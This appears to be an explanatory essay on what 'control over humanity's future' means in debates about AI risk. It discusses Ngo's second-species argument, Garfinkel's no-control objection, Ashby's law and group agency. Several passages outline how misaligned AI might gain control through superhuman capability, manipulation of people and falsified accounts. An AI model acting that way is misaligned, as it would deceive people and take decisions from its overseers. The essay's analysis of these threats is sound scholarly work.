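# What control over humanity's future means and whether humans have it now

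## The fear of losing control and the objection that there is none to lose

Control over humanity's future means, roughly, people's ability to decide where their civilization goes in the long run and to get it there. The phrase comes up mostly in debates about artificial intelligence. People who worry about advanced AI used to talk mainly about extinction. Now they often talk about humanity "losing control of its future", which also includes futures where people survive but machines make all the important decisions. Some critics, including some who worry about AI themselves, object to the phrase because they think nobody controls the course of history now, so there is no control to lose.

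Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what control is, and few people who use the word define it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what anyone would be losing. They also separate the worry that people lose control of an AI system, so that they can no longer constrain what it does, from the worry that people lose control of the things they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Writers often imply that the first leads to the second without explaining how. The objection that there is no control to lose is about control of the future. It does not apply to control of an AI system, because an engineer who can switch a program off today can lose the ability to do so.

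### Where control enters the argument about AI

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) sets out one of the more careful versions of the worry. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does well on a broad range of intellectual tasks, as a person can. Ngo argues that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. Machines that became much better at both, and would not obey humans, might leave humanity second to them in power. Ngo calls this the "second species" argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem, because gorillas' prospects now depend more on what humans do than on what gorillas do.

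The argument has four steps:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it ought to serve. Suppose a firm trains a system to raise its profits, and the system comes to want high figures in the accounts, whether or not they are honest. That system is misaligned, but it is more a nuisance than a disaster as long as the auditors can catch it and the firm can replace it. Even a world with many much cleverer misaligned machines could turn out tolerably if they never got to decide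 anything important, so the argument for catastrophe depends on the step about control.

Ngo is more confident of that step than of the ones about the machines' goals, assuming in each case that the earlier steps hold. He expects the AIs to gain control through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination. He thinks the outcome would depend on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them, and how well humans cooperate. These considerations all concern how machines might gain control, so they leave open whether anyone has it beforehand.

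The argument may not require that anyone controls the future now. The first settlers on an empty island gain control of it without taking it from anybody. Ngo says humanity might lose "the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future", and people can have an ability that they have never used. Others say more directly that humans would lose control. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes this loss as a numbered step. ("X-risk" is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or to its long-run prospects.) AI systems become much more competent than humans at making decisions, so people hand most decisions over to them, and the systems gain control of others through manipulation. Once AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control of the future. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Robert Wiblin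 in August 2025 that humans could lose control in this way even if every AI did exactly what its operators wanted. His version therefore depends even more on what "control" means.

Katja Grace (2022), in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds "control" vague and doubts that it is zero-sum, meaning that one party's gain must be another's loss. She also applies the standard argument for AI risk to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things far beyond any individual. By the same reasoning, they should be able to take control of the future from humans, yet few people consider them an existential threat. Grace guesses that someone could clear up the vagueness without endangering the argument. Still, her example implies that either humans can keep control of the future alongside many powerful organisations with their own goals,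 or they lost it some time ago.

### The objection

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, applies the second possibility to earlier history. He points out that ten thousand years ago nobody decided that settled farming should replace hunting and gathering, that states should grow more complex, that slavery and disease should become more common, or that social hierarchies should become stricter. He thinks the transition to the modern world was much the same, since nobody chose it in any meaningful way and perhaps nobody really understood it. He infers that no generation gets to choose the future as long as there is strong competition or substantial drift, which is change in a society's traits or values that nobody chose and that no competitive advantage explains.

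Garfinkel accepts that some groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence. But influencing an outcome only means making a difference to it, and a group can make a very large difference without being able to choose the outcome.

The examples alone do not establish the general rule. Nobody chose the spread of slavery, but people might still have been able to prevent it. To show that they could not have, one needs a reason why people who can see where things are heading would carry on regardless. Competition provides such a reason through a collective action problem, in which each party does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off.

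Suppose ten fishing fleets share the same waters. A fleet that expands earns 3 more units of income, but its extra boats thin out the fish, which costs every fleet 1 unit, including the one that expanded. Expanding therefore leaves a fleet 2 units better off whatever the other nine do, because their boats cost it the same amount whether or not it expands.

| Other fleets that expand | Result for a fleet that holds back | Result for a fleet that expands |
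|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 5 | −5 | −3 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

Each fleet therefore expands. Each gains 3 but loses 1 for each of the ten expansions, so it ends at minus 7. All ten could have stayed at 0 if none had expanded.

Every owner in this example can work out in advance that they will all end at minus 7. Each owner decides the size of their own fleet, but none can decide how many fish are left. An owner who holds back on principle while the others expand ends at minus 9 and spares the other fleets a loss of 1 each. This seems to be the kind of thing Garfinkel has in mind when he says that competition takes the choice away. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the same thing on the largest scale an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

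A levy of 3 on every expansion would let the fleets avoid this outcome. It would turn the gain of 2 into a loss of 1, so none of the ten would expand. But somebody would have to be able to collect the levy from all ten. The calculation shows what happens without such a body and doesn't rule one out. So the fishing example supports Garfinkel's rule, including its condition that competition stays strong, but not the idea that people can never choose. Assadi also thinks that certain political arrangements could in principle stop the competitive pressure.

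The engineer Edward A. Lee answers no to the title question of *Are We Losing Control?* (2021): "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He first asks who "we" are. If the word means everyone alive, 7.8 billion people when he wrote, he finds the idea that they collectively control anything "patently absurd". He also considers the engineers of Silicon Valley, the investors of Wall Street and the politicians, and settles on none of them. He has as much trouble with the word "control". He compares steering technology to driving a car while the road map keeps changing, partly because of the turns the driver has already taken. He also thinks that technologies evolve more than anyone designs them.

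Directly afterwards he adds that people should not give up, because they can still nudge the process, and gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. But a crew that can redirect a supertanker has control of it, even if the ship turns slowly. Lee's abstract makes only the weaker claim that humans have much less control than they think, and they could still lose the control they do have. The essay makes a fair case that people have little control over technology, but the argument that we "can't lose what we don't have" works only if people have none.

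Two economists have made claims that are easy to confuse with this one. Tyler Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, observes that no one at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes ahead. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about where AI will lead, and favours going ahead with it. His point is about foresight, and people can have either foresight or control without the other. The fishing fleets can't stop what they see coming, and a driver in fog can still steer by correcting as the road appears. Robin Hanson (2023), in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, argues that the default future "was never going to be aligned", with or without AI. Human cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, and he expects the change to become much faster, so our descendants will probably hold values quite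 unlike ours. That may well be true, but it concerns whether people alive now would like the result. Later generations could freely choose a way of life that would appal their ancestors. Garfinkel distinguishes whether the outcome will be worse from whether people will have less freedom to choose it.

### The objection in premises

Stripped of its examples, the no-control objection comes to this:

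1. People can lose only what they hold.
2. Humanity holds control of its future only if someone directs that future.
3. Nobody directs it.
4. So humanity holds no control of its future and has none to lose.

The conclusion follows if "control" means the same thing throughout the argument. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise or show that the meaning of "control" shifts.

The claim that people can lose only what they hold is less certain than it seems, because an heir can lose an inheritance before receiving any of it. One early reply to Garfinkel was that humanity may never have controlled its future but may still have the potential to do so, which misaligned AI could destroy. Gorillas never directed their own future in any sense that Lee would accept, yet it would be odd to say that they had nothing to lose when humans arrived. So one question is whether humanity really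 has an unused ability to steer its future, or whether "potential" is just a hopeful way to describe having no such ability.

The premise that control requires someone who directs raises the questions of what control requires beyond influence and whether a group can be the "someone". A firm or a state can set a goal and organise people to reach it. Humanity as a whole has no obvious way of doing either, which is roughly what Lee finds absurd, although people also control a great deal in their own lives. Control may also not require anyone to direct. Nobody directs the world economy, but it has always needed people to work in it and buy from it, and perhaps this has kept it more or less serving their interests.

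Whether anybody directs the future is mostly a historical question. Farming is one large case, but the premise that nobody does holds only if markets, new technologies and rivalry between states show the same pattern. Any occasions when people agreed on a goal for the whole world and then reached it would be evidence against it. One good example would refute the claim that nobody ever has directed the future, but it would take many, on important matters, to cast doubt on the weaker claim that nobody usually does.

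Garfinkel does not think the objection means AI is safe. He can imagine AI progress leading to a future that is "super alienating and bad", and he offers three ways to restate the worry without talking about losing control of the future. He notes that being able to choose the future is valuable only if people would choose something better than what would have happened by default. He thinks the objection could change where effort goes. If Garfinkel is right, someone who had assumed that solving alignment comes close to giving humanity control of its future should expect somewhat less from technical alignment research and relatively more from work on coordination.

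## Control, influence and power

Chin and colleagues define control in a way that distinguishes it from the kind of influence Garfinkel attributes to the early Christians. They say people are in control when they can set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of states any of which would satisfy them.

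Nobody controls the sunrise in this sense, even if they want the sun to come up tomorrow, because it will come up whatever they do. Someone who wins the lottery honestly had to buy a ticket, but they don't control the draw either, because buying a ticket nearly always fails to win. Faster-than-light travel is also beyond anyone's control, because nobody can plausibly attain it. What people can plausibly attain changes over time. For most of history nobody could have set out to put a person on the moon, but by the middle of the twentieth century a government could.

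Engineers and managers tend to define control as getting a machine or a workforce to do what somebody intends, regardless of where the intention came from. For Chin and colleagues, choosing the goal is as much a part of control as reaching it. A thermostat can keep an office within two degrees of 20°C all winter, but the person who set the dial controls the temperature.

### What being in control requires

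People in control must be able to set goals and replace goals that fail. A jobseeker whose applications keep failing can apply elsewhere or eventually decide to retire early. A group can lose this ability while keeping all its money and equipment if its members can no longer make decisions together.

The goals need not be explicit. Chin and colleagues think that the field of mathematics has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although nobody ever adopted it, because one can infer it from what mathematicians do. They admit that attributing goals in this way is rather subjective. The method seems too permissive for the question about humanity's future. Humanity has been getting richer for two centuries, so an observer could infer that it had the goal of getting richer and achieved it. But the observer could infer in the same way that humanity had the goal of heating the atmosphere.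 A stricter test would count something as a goal only if people would have changed course when they began to fall short of it.

Changing course takes a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, then sensing again to see what the intervention did. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the boiler on or off. Whoever makes the decisions also needs a model of the surroundings good enough to predict what each intervention would do. Interventions can be indirect. A delivery company sets routes and pays a bonus for meeting a delivery target, and its drivers then make choices that get the parcels there on time.

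The loop also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety. A heating system has to cope with a blizzard as well as a mild day. The loop must also respond quickly and often enough, since a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless with any boiler. Capacity doesn't help if nobody will use it. If someone has set the boiler never to run at full power, the room will still be cold in a blizzard.

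Finally, the people and parts that do the work must have goals that fit the overall goal. A driver's wish to learn the guitar after work doesn't affect the delivery company, but a wish to finish early by leaving parcels in a ditch does. The ten fishing fleets met the other requirements but not this one.

Capacity and alignment can conflict. Giving a driver more discretion makes it easier to detour round a closed road but also to pursue goals the company does not share, while strict rules make both harder.

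### Ashby's law

The idea of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped develop cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Under his law, a controller with too few responses cannot reduce the variation in outcomes below a certain limit.

Suppose a controller faces 12 possible disturbances and has 3 possible responses, and that each response leads to a different outcome for every disturbance. The controller can then produce the same outcome for at most 3 disturbances, by using a different response to each. Even with the best choice of responses, the 12 disturbances will therefore lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes.

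Take a room that would match the temperature outdoors if nobody heated it. Outdoors it can be any whole number of degrees from 8 to 19, which makes 12 possibilities, and the heater can add 0, 1 or 2 degrees. If it is 8 outside the heater adds 2, if it is 9 it adds 1, and if it is 10 it adds nothing, so the room ends at 10 in each case. The next three outdoor temperatures all give 13, the next three 16 and the last three 19. More settings, each adding one degree more than the one before, would narrow the range:

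| Heater settings | Fewest possible room temperatures | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (adds 0) | 12 | every degree from 8 to 19 |
| 3 (adds 0 to 2) | 4 | 10, 13, 16, 19 |
| 6 (adds 0 to 5) | 2 | 13, 19 |
| 12 (adds 0 to 11) | 1 | 19 |

On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, gives the law in this form:

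V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) that of the disturbances and V(R) that of the responses. K is the variety that passive buffering removes before the controller acts. In bits, the minimum for the room with three settings and no buffering is about 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, or 4 distinguishable outcomes. If thick walls reduce the number of temperatures that reach the room from 12 to 6, K is 1 and the minimum falls to 2 outcomes.

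People often quote a stronger version, in which a controller always needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version because it ignores buffering. Its example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, which is normally enough to find food and escape poisons in a fairly complex environment.

Ashby's law does not imply that the world is too complicated for anyone to control, because the variety of responses a controller needs depends largely on how exact the goal is. The heater with three settings cannot hold the room at 19 degrees, but it can reliably keep it at 10 or above, even on the coldest days, when the room would otherwise be colder than that. Avoiding nuclear war for a century is also a coarse goal, since a vast number of different futures would satisfy it. Fixing what people will believe in the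 year 3000 would require a far greater variety of responses.

### Influence, power, prediction and causation

A skier who accidentally sets off an avalanche that blocks the road below has merely caused the blockage, because the avalanche served none of the skier's goals and the skier could not direct where it went.

Gavrilo Princip had influence without control. He shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 because he wanted to free the South Slavs from Austria-Hungary. The killing helped to start the First World War, which led to the creation of a South Slav state some months after Princip died in prison. Like a lottery winner, he got roughly what he wanted by a method nobody could have relied on.

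Power is the capacity to produce large effects, especially by making other people do things. An occupying army may be able to impose a curfew on a whole city and still have no way of getting the friendly, peaceful province that its government wants. Someone who lives off their own vegetable patch has power over nobody and may have considerable control over what they eat. (Chin and colleagues add that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest.)

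Prediction is also different from control. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse many years ahead but can't change it. Control requires some prediction, mainly of what the next intervention will do.

Writers on politics also speak of "steering", which is easily mistaken for control. In *Steering*, the sociologist Renate Mayntz explains that political scientists use the German word, *Steuerung*, to mean a deliberate political attempt to guide society or parts of it, including the economy. Such attempts can fail, so a history full of them would do little to answer the no-control objection.

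The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, uses "control" more broadly and distinguishes three orders of it. A person who eats when hungry has first-order control. Languages, laws and the price system provide second-order control by coordinating many people without any one person directing them. Public policy is third-order control. It works as a kind of feedback, in which people who dislike the overall results act together to change them.

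Public policy can count as control under Chin and colleagues' definition. The price system fits less easily, because it helps buyers and sellers reach their own goals without anyone choosing the overall result. Calling it control would be too easy an answer to the objection that humans have no control, because Garfinkel could agree that prices and laws coordinate people and still say that nobody chooses where they lead.

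### Controlling an AI and controlling the future

Suppose each of the ten fishing fleets hands its planning to an AI that does exactly what the owner asks and stops whenever the owner says so. The owners fully control their AIs, but they still don't control what happens to the fish. Each owner asks for the most profitable plan, each AI works out that expanding pays, and all ten fleets end at minus 7 as before.

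People can also lose control of a program without losing control of the future. If a program copied itself onto computers all over the world and nobody could delete it, but it did nothing except use a little electricity, hardly any of people's plans would suffer. Anyone who argues that losing control of an AI would lead to losing control of the future therefore has to explain what the AI would do to put people's goals out of reach. For this step, most arguments about AI catastrophe rely on the AI being misaligned and more capable than people.

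People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention that courts could be swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, and journals with fake submissions. A swamped court would become worse at telling true claims from false ones, without anyone else becoming better at it. Grace's doubt about whether control is zero-sum looks justified on this definition, since everyone can lose control at once, and two neighbours who agree to mend a shared road can both gain some.

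### Control by whom, and of what

Nobody has absolute control, because any control loop can fail and no controller is ready for every possible disturbance. People can control a larger result without controlling its parts. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a shepherd with a dog can move the flock where it should go without controlling each sheep all the time. The delivery company controls whether the parcels arrive but lets the drivers decide how to take the bends.

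Chin and colleagues express this with a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is the set of means (the "system") that someone uses to reach it. The value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the means are good enough to reach it reliably. Someone is in control of g if they have at least one s available for which f(g, s) = yes. The value can be "yes" for one goal and "no" for another, even if one is a sub-goal of the other.

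They conclude that a claim about control should always specify who has it and at what level. For claims about the long run, it helps to split the level into the variable, the precision and the period. A central bank might be able to keep yearly inflation within one percentage point of its target over five years but be unable to fix next month's figure to a tenth of a point, so the question of whether it "controls inflation" could fairly be answered yes or no. The claim that humanity controls its future specifies none of the three. It is also unclear about who has the control, since "humanity" might mean separate people, organised groups or the species as a whole.

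The function works less well for judging whether someone is in control in general. Chin and colleagues count people as in control if they set only plausible goals and use means that can reliably achieve them. A prisoner who has learned to want only a tidy cell could therefore pass a test that an ambitious president would probably fail.

Their verbal definition works better because it concerns the ability to set goals, so one can ask how many worthwhile goals a person could reach if they chose to. By that measure, the prisoner has very little control. The definition also shows how people could lose control without noticing. Their goals would become unreachable one after another, and they would stop wanting each one at about the time they lost the ability to reach it.

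### Opposite verdicts on one case

Chin and colleagues leave what counts as "plausible" or "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. This is reasonable for a definition that has to cover thermostats, teachers and governments, but it means two people can apply the definition to the same facts and disagree.

Suppose, for illustration, that governments work hard to prevent nuclear war and the chance of one is still 1% in any year. If "reliably" means at least 95% of the time, governments have control over avoiding nuclear war for five years, because their chance of success is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. They do not have control over avoiding it for six years, because the chance falls to 0.99⁶, or about 94.1%. Over a century, it is only about 37%. Two people could therefore agree on the facts and on the meaning of "control" but disagree about whether governments have it, because they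 have different periods in mind.

The word "plausibly" also causes a problem because it lets people on either side explain away the evidence against them. Anyone who believes that humanity is in control can excuse its failures by saying that the goals were never plausible. They can say, for example, that the failure to abolish war is no evidence of a lack of control, because perhaps nobody could have abolished it. A critic can dismiss the successes as things that would have happened anyway. Perhaps the world would have stopped using ozone-destroying chemicals even without the treaty that phased them out, because substitutes were on the way. The best protection is probably to settle the goal, the period and the standard of success before looking at what happened, and to ask what people at the time had good reason to expect in each case.

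### Whether anyone can control a social system

Some theorists think no definition of this kind could fit a society. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann described the economy, law and politics as separate systems, each of which reproduces itself through its own operations. On this view, a new law affects the economy only by changing costs and prices, so its effect depends on how the economy works as well as on what the legislature wanted.

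In a 2025 text that Chin and colleagues discuss, Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec draw on Luhmann to argue that nobody can command a system from outside and that outsiders can only "perturb" it. In their view, political systems are more like turbulent ecologies than machines, and controlling them is a fantasy. They instead recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system operates and intervening in ways it can sustain by its own logic.

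Chin and colleagues reply that attunement, described this way, is very close to control. The delivery company already works this way, since it shapes its drivers' incentives but does not drive the trucks. If people understand a system well enough to reliably get what they want by intervening in it, they control it, though imperfectly. On this view, the dispute is largely about whether to stress the limits of what outsiders can do or the ability they still have.

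This seems right but incomplete. The levy of 3 on expanding a fishing fleet makes expansion unprofitable, so all ten owners hold back without being ordered to. But it works so well because the example fixes in advance how they will respond. Real owners might hide boats, register them abroad or campaign against whoever set the levy, which might then disrupt the fishing industry without achieving its purpose. So shaping conditions can be control, depending on how regularly the people who do it get the result they intended.

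Watson and Brezovec's theory cannot settle whether humans have control because, as Chin and colleagues point out, its assumptions already rule control out. Someone who starts from those assumptions can describe even the most successful policy as a perturbation that happened to turn out well.

Luhmann's account of steering may leave more room for control. *Notes on Niklas Luhmann's Opinion of Political Steering* (Huang, 2019) reports that, for Luhmann, steering usually means reducing a difference that the system sets for itself. A thermostat similarly closes the gap between the actual temperature and the setting, except that it does not choose the setting. On this account, a system could steer itself even if nobody could steer it from outside. Self-steering is the only kind that could give humanity control of its future, because nobody stands outside humanity to steer it. But the economy,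 law and politics are only parts of a society, so even if each of them can steer itself, it does not follow that humanity can.

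## Individual, institutional and civilizational control

Individual control is a person's control over their own life and immediate surroundings. Institutional control belongs to a group with a way of making decisions, such as a firm or a state, and covers whatever the group can reliably bring about. Civilizational control would be the control of humanity as a whole over its long-run course.

Food production can illustrate the three levels of control, with a farmer who grows wheat on 50 hectares, her country's ministry of agriculture, and the whole system of farms, ships, traders and shops that feeds the world. The farmer decides each autumn what to sow, and unless the weather is terrible she gets roughly the crop she planned. She can also decide to retire and sell the land. But she can't set the price of wheat. If she harvests 350 tonnes and the world harvests 800 million, her crop is less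 than one part in two million of the supply, so withholding it would not noticeably change the price. These figures are illustrative.

The ministry can do things that no farmer could sensibly attempt. Suppose the country eats 4 million tonnes of wheat a year and the ministry wants to be able to replace a quarter of one year's supply. It needs a reserve of 1 million tonnes, which it can build in five years by buying 200,000 tonnes a year. But it can't decide how much wheat other countries grow or whether they will sell any. It also depends on farmers who know which of their fields flood.

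The world food system feeds most of about 8 billion people, yet no single body decides how much wheat the world grows. When the price rises, farmers in many countries sow more, which can make the system look as if someone were running it to keep everybody fed. But if people wanted something else from the system, such as less damage to the soil, they would have to persuade a great many farmers, firms and governments one by one, because no central authority could make the change.

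Each of these definitions pairs a holder with what the holder controls, and other pairings are possible. A dictator who ruled the whole world would be one person in control of civilization's course. That is far more than individual control as defined here, but it isn't control by humanity.

### What makes a group an agent

A group can't have control unless it can form goals. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups can. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises their 2011 book, *Group Agency*, in which they first set out what any agent needs and then argue that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet those requirements.

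*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have a representation of how things are (its beliefs), a representation of how it would like things to be (its goals), and the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs. The ministry meets all three if its statistics show that the reserve is 300,000 tonnes short, its official target is a full reserve, and its buyers purchase wheat as a result. If the buyers never saw the statistics and bought whatever their friends were selling, the ministry would fail the third condition.

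The conditions for agency are not very demanding, and List accepts that one can interpret even a thermostat as meeting them. So a group can be an agent in this sense and still lack control, which also requires being able to choose and drop goals.

A crowd fails even the easier test. List imagines pedestrians whose movements happen to combine into a stampede that injures people. Every pedestrian has beliefs and goals, but the crowd has none of its own, and he thinks treating it as an agent would be implausible.

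The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that a group's attitudes are only the attitudes of its members. In his view, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is only to say that all or most industrial workers are. List concedes that Quinton may be right about a social class but thinks he is wrong about firms and courts. One reason to agree with List is that a court can reach a verdict that most of its judges reject, without any of them making a mistake.

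### Three judges and two conditions

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. The law says that the defendant is liable if the contract forbade a certain act and the defendant did it, and not otherwise. The judges see the case like this:

| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
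| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each judge's views are consistent. But if the court takes the majority view on every question, it holds that the contract forbade the act, that the defendant did it, and that the defendant is not liable. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. More careful thought by the judges might not remove it, since all three already reason correctly from their beliefs.

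The court needs a procedure that stops it from adopting all three majority views at once. Pettit compares two in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. The judges can debate the two conditions and then vote only on whether the defendant is liable, in which case the defendant wins 2 to 1. Or they can vote on each condition and let those votes determine the verdict, in which case the defendant loses, although only Judge A thinks both conditions hold.

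With the first procedure, the court stays consistent by taking no position on the conditions, so the next person with a similar contract doesn't learn what it forbids. The second gives the court reasons that it can apply in later cases, so it suits a group that wants to pursue the same goals for decades, but the group will sometimes do what most of its members think is wrong.

Members can also exploit a procedure. Suppose the judges vote on the conditions and Judge B cares mainly about the verdict. B can claim to believe that the contract allowed the act. That condition then fails by 2 to 1 and the defendant wins. Most of the judges wanted that verdict anyway, so B arguably hasn't harmed the majority. But B alone has made the court's official view of the contract one that only Judge C believes. An outsider who treated the court as a single mind would have trouble explaining the decision.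 So even when an institution seems to be in control, a few of its members may be using it to get what they want.

### Whether humanity meets the requirements

The discursive dilemma can affect goals as well as verdicts. Suppose humanity consists of three equally large countries, and the majority view on any question counts as humanity's view. The countries consider whether to adopt the goal of ending hunger by 2050. Country B thinks economic growth will be enough to end hunger by then, and country C thinks the goal is too expensive.

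| | Should the world end hunger by 2050? | Would that take a large common fund? | Should the countries pay into one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Country B | Yes | No | No |
| Country C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Humanity would then want to end hunger, believe that this takes a common fund, and refuse to pay for one. The officials in a ministry could divide in the same way, but their minister could settle the matter by finding the money or dropping the goal, and the ministry would act on that decision. Nobody has the authority to settle it for all countries.

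Of List's three conditions, humanity best meets the one about beliefs. Scientists and statisticians in different countries agree on a great deal, including roughly how much wheat the world grows. Humanity does worse on goals. Nearly everyone wants to avoid starving, but these are 8 billion similar wishes, each about a different person, and someone can hold such a wish without caring much whether strangers eat. Humanity mostly fails the condition about action, because no process regularly turns what most people believe and want into what they do together.

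Humanity includes every farmer, ship's crew and scientist, so it can do anything that any person or institution can do. Its trouble is choosing what to do. A ministry has far fewer possible responses to a bad harvest than humanity does, but a much better way of choosing one.

Requiring a formal procedure may be too strict. Chin and colleagues think loosely organised communities can also hold control. One of their examples is a group of mathematicians, formed in France in the 1930s, that published a rigorous account of modern mathematics under the invented name Nicolas Bourbaki. Its members shared an ideal of what mathematics should be and met regularly to criticise every draft together. Mathematics as a whole produces theorems without such meetings.

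Mathematics can manage without anything like a ministry partly because its goal is easy to divide. If two mathematicians disagree about which problems matter, both can carry on proving things. A common grain reserve, by contrast, fails if enough participants leave the buying to others. Informal communities can probably reach goals that many people can advance separately. But when a goal requires people to do compatible things at the same time, including some things they would rather not do, it is hard to see how humanity could reach it reliably without something closer to a ministry.

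### "In the driver's seat"

Chin and colleagues treat humanity as the largest of three scales of control, above individuals and "coordinated groups". They say humanity differs from a coordinated group in kind as well as size, because nobody is in charge of it, nobody has spelled out its aims, and nobody designed a loop for it to steer by. In their view humanity's goals "are not set but emerge" as huge numbers of people and organisations trade, argue and pass on their customs. Yet they also say that throughout history humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" in setting and achieving its goals.

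The two claims look contradictory, since humanity can't have been setting goals that are not set. They can be reconciled if the second means only that nobody else controlled humanity's future. That is true as far as anyone knows, but it would also be true if humanity had no control either.

Another view is that humanity sets its goals slowly, through the choices of many people. Chin and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they discuss religion. They write that during the third-century Plague of Cyprian, pagans in Rome left the sick to die while Christians nursed them. More people survived as a result, the population noticed, and Christianity began to flourish. They also suggest that the bans on pork in Judaism and beef in Hinduism suited those societies' farming conditions.

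These examples don't show humanity setting a goal. Each concerns one society or religion, and other societies went on eating pork and beef. In the account of Rome, people saw how Christians behaved and chose to join them, but each convert was choosing a religion for themselves, and the empire could become Christian without anyone choosing that outcome. A custom can also spread because the people who follow it survive more often, whether or not anyone adopts it for that reason. If Christians nursed one another through the plague, their share of the population could have grown even without conversions.

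The best way to reconcile the claims is probably that humanity has no permanent control loop, but people can put one together for a particular purpose, much as a village without a fire brigade can still form a line to pass buckets. Chin and colleagues cite the response to the thinning of the ozone layer as a working loop at the scale of humanity. They add that the United Nations can be said to have acted on humanity's behalf when it set the Millennium Development Goals and the Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets on matters such as poverty and health. They think the slowness of such institutions may even be an advantage, because it gives people time to check whether a new goal is a good one.

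This makes the two claims compatible but weakens the second. All of these examples date from the last fifty years, so they can't support a statement about most of history. The development goals mainly show that the United Nations can set targets, not that it can reach them. The remaining claim is that humanity has sometimes been in control, for some goals, in recent times.

Even then, it isn't obvious that humanity was in control. States negotiated the ozone agreement, and Chin and colleagues list the international system among the coordinated groups, although they admit that its goals are emergent and sometimes contested. The agreement could therefore count as institutional control, because states made it, or as civilizational control, because it covered the whole planet. Both descriptions seem reasonable as long as the states were acting for their people, but "civilizational" gets harder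 to defend if a few governments decide for everyone else.

### Inferring control at one level from control at another

Suppose every farmer in the world has full control over what they sow. After a year of high wheat prices, many of them sow more wheat, and the extra supply pushes the price below the cost of growing it. None of the farmers planned this slump, even though they all got the harvest they planned. Control by institutions doesn't add up to control of the whole either. In a bad year, every ministry might ban exports to protect its own reserve. Each ban keeps wheat in the country, but countries that have to import their food may be unable to buy any.

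Human control over the long-run future does not imply that individuals control their own lives, either. A world food authority could assign a crop to every field and a diet to every household, keep everyone fed for a century, and decide what farming will look like in the year 2200. The authority would control the long-run course of the food system, but a farmer would no longer choose what to sow, when to retire or what to eat.

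Whether control by the authority counts as control by humanity depends on whether people can change the authority's aims. If they can vote it out and replace its goals, they have some control through it as a group, although the farmer, with one vote among billions, has almost none as an individual. If it answers to nobody, the institution controls the future, and humanity as a whole may have less control than before.

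An organization can control something even if no individual does, so people are also wrong to infer that nobody controls it. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had very bad safety standards and was sloppy at every level, but nobody's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm. Even if no single employee could have made the ferries safe, the company could have, by changing its rules and making sure that the crews followed them.

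List doesn't treat a shortfall in individual blame as enough to make the company responsible. No one was to blame for the stampede either, and he thinks such a case may just be bad luck. He argues that a group can be responsible only if it can make moral judgments about its choices, has access to the information it needs to judge them, and has the freedom and control to make them. Unlike a random crowd, a company can meet these conditions.

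The no-control objection must therefore show both that no single person or government directs the future and that people and governments are not organised in a way that lets them direct it together. Humanity is currently more organised than the pedestrians but much less organised than the ferry company, so the objection looks stronger when applied to humanity than it would if applied to a firm.

Garfinkel uses *The Matrix* to separate control of the long-run future from control of one's own life. In the film, machines keep people unconscious in pods and feed them the experience of ordinary life in a simulated city. Garfinkel suggests that these people may not have much less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but that they certainly have much less control over their own lives. The hunter-gatherers could at least choose to get up and walk to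 the river. This fits one of the worries he thinks people should state instead of "losing control of the future", which is that if AI goes badly, even the most powerful individuals may have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. That could happen even if the no-control objection is right about the long run.

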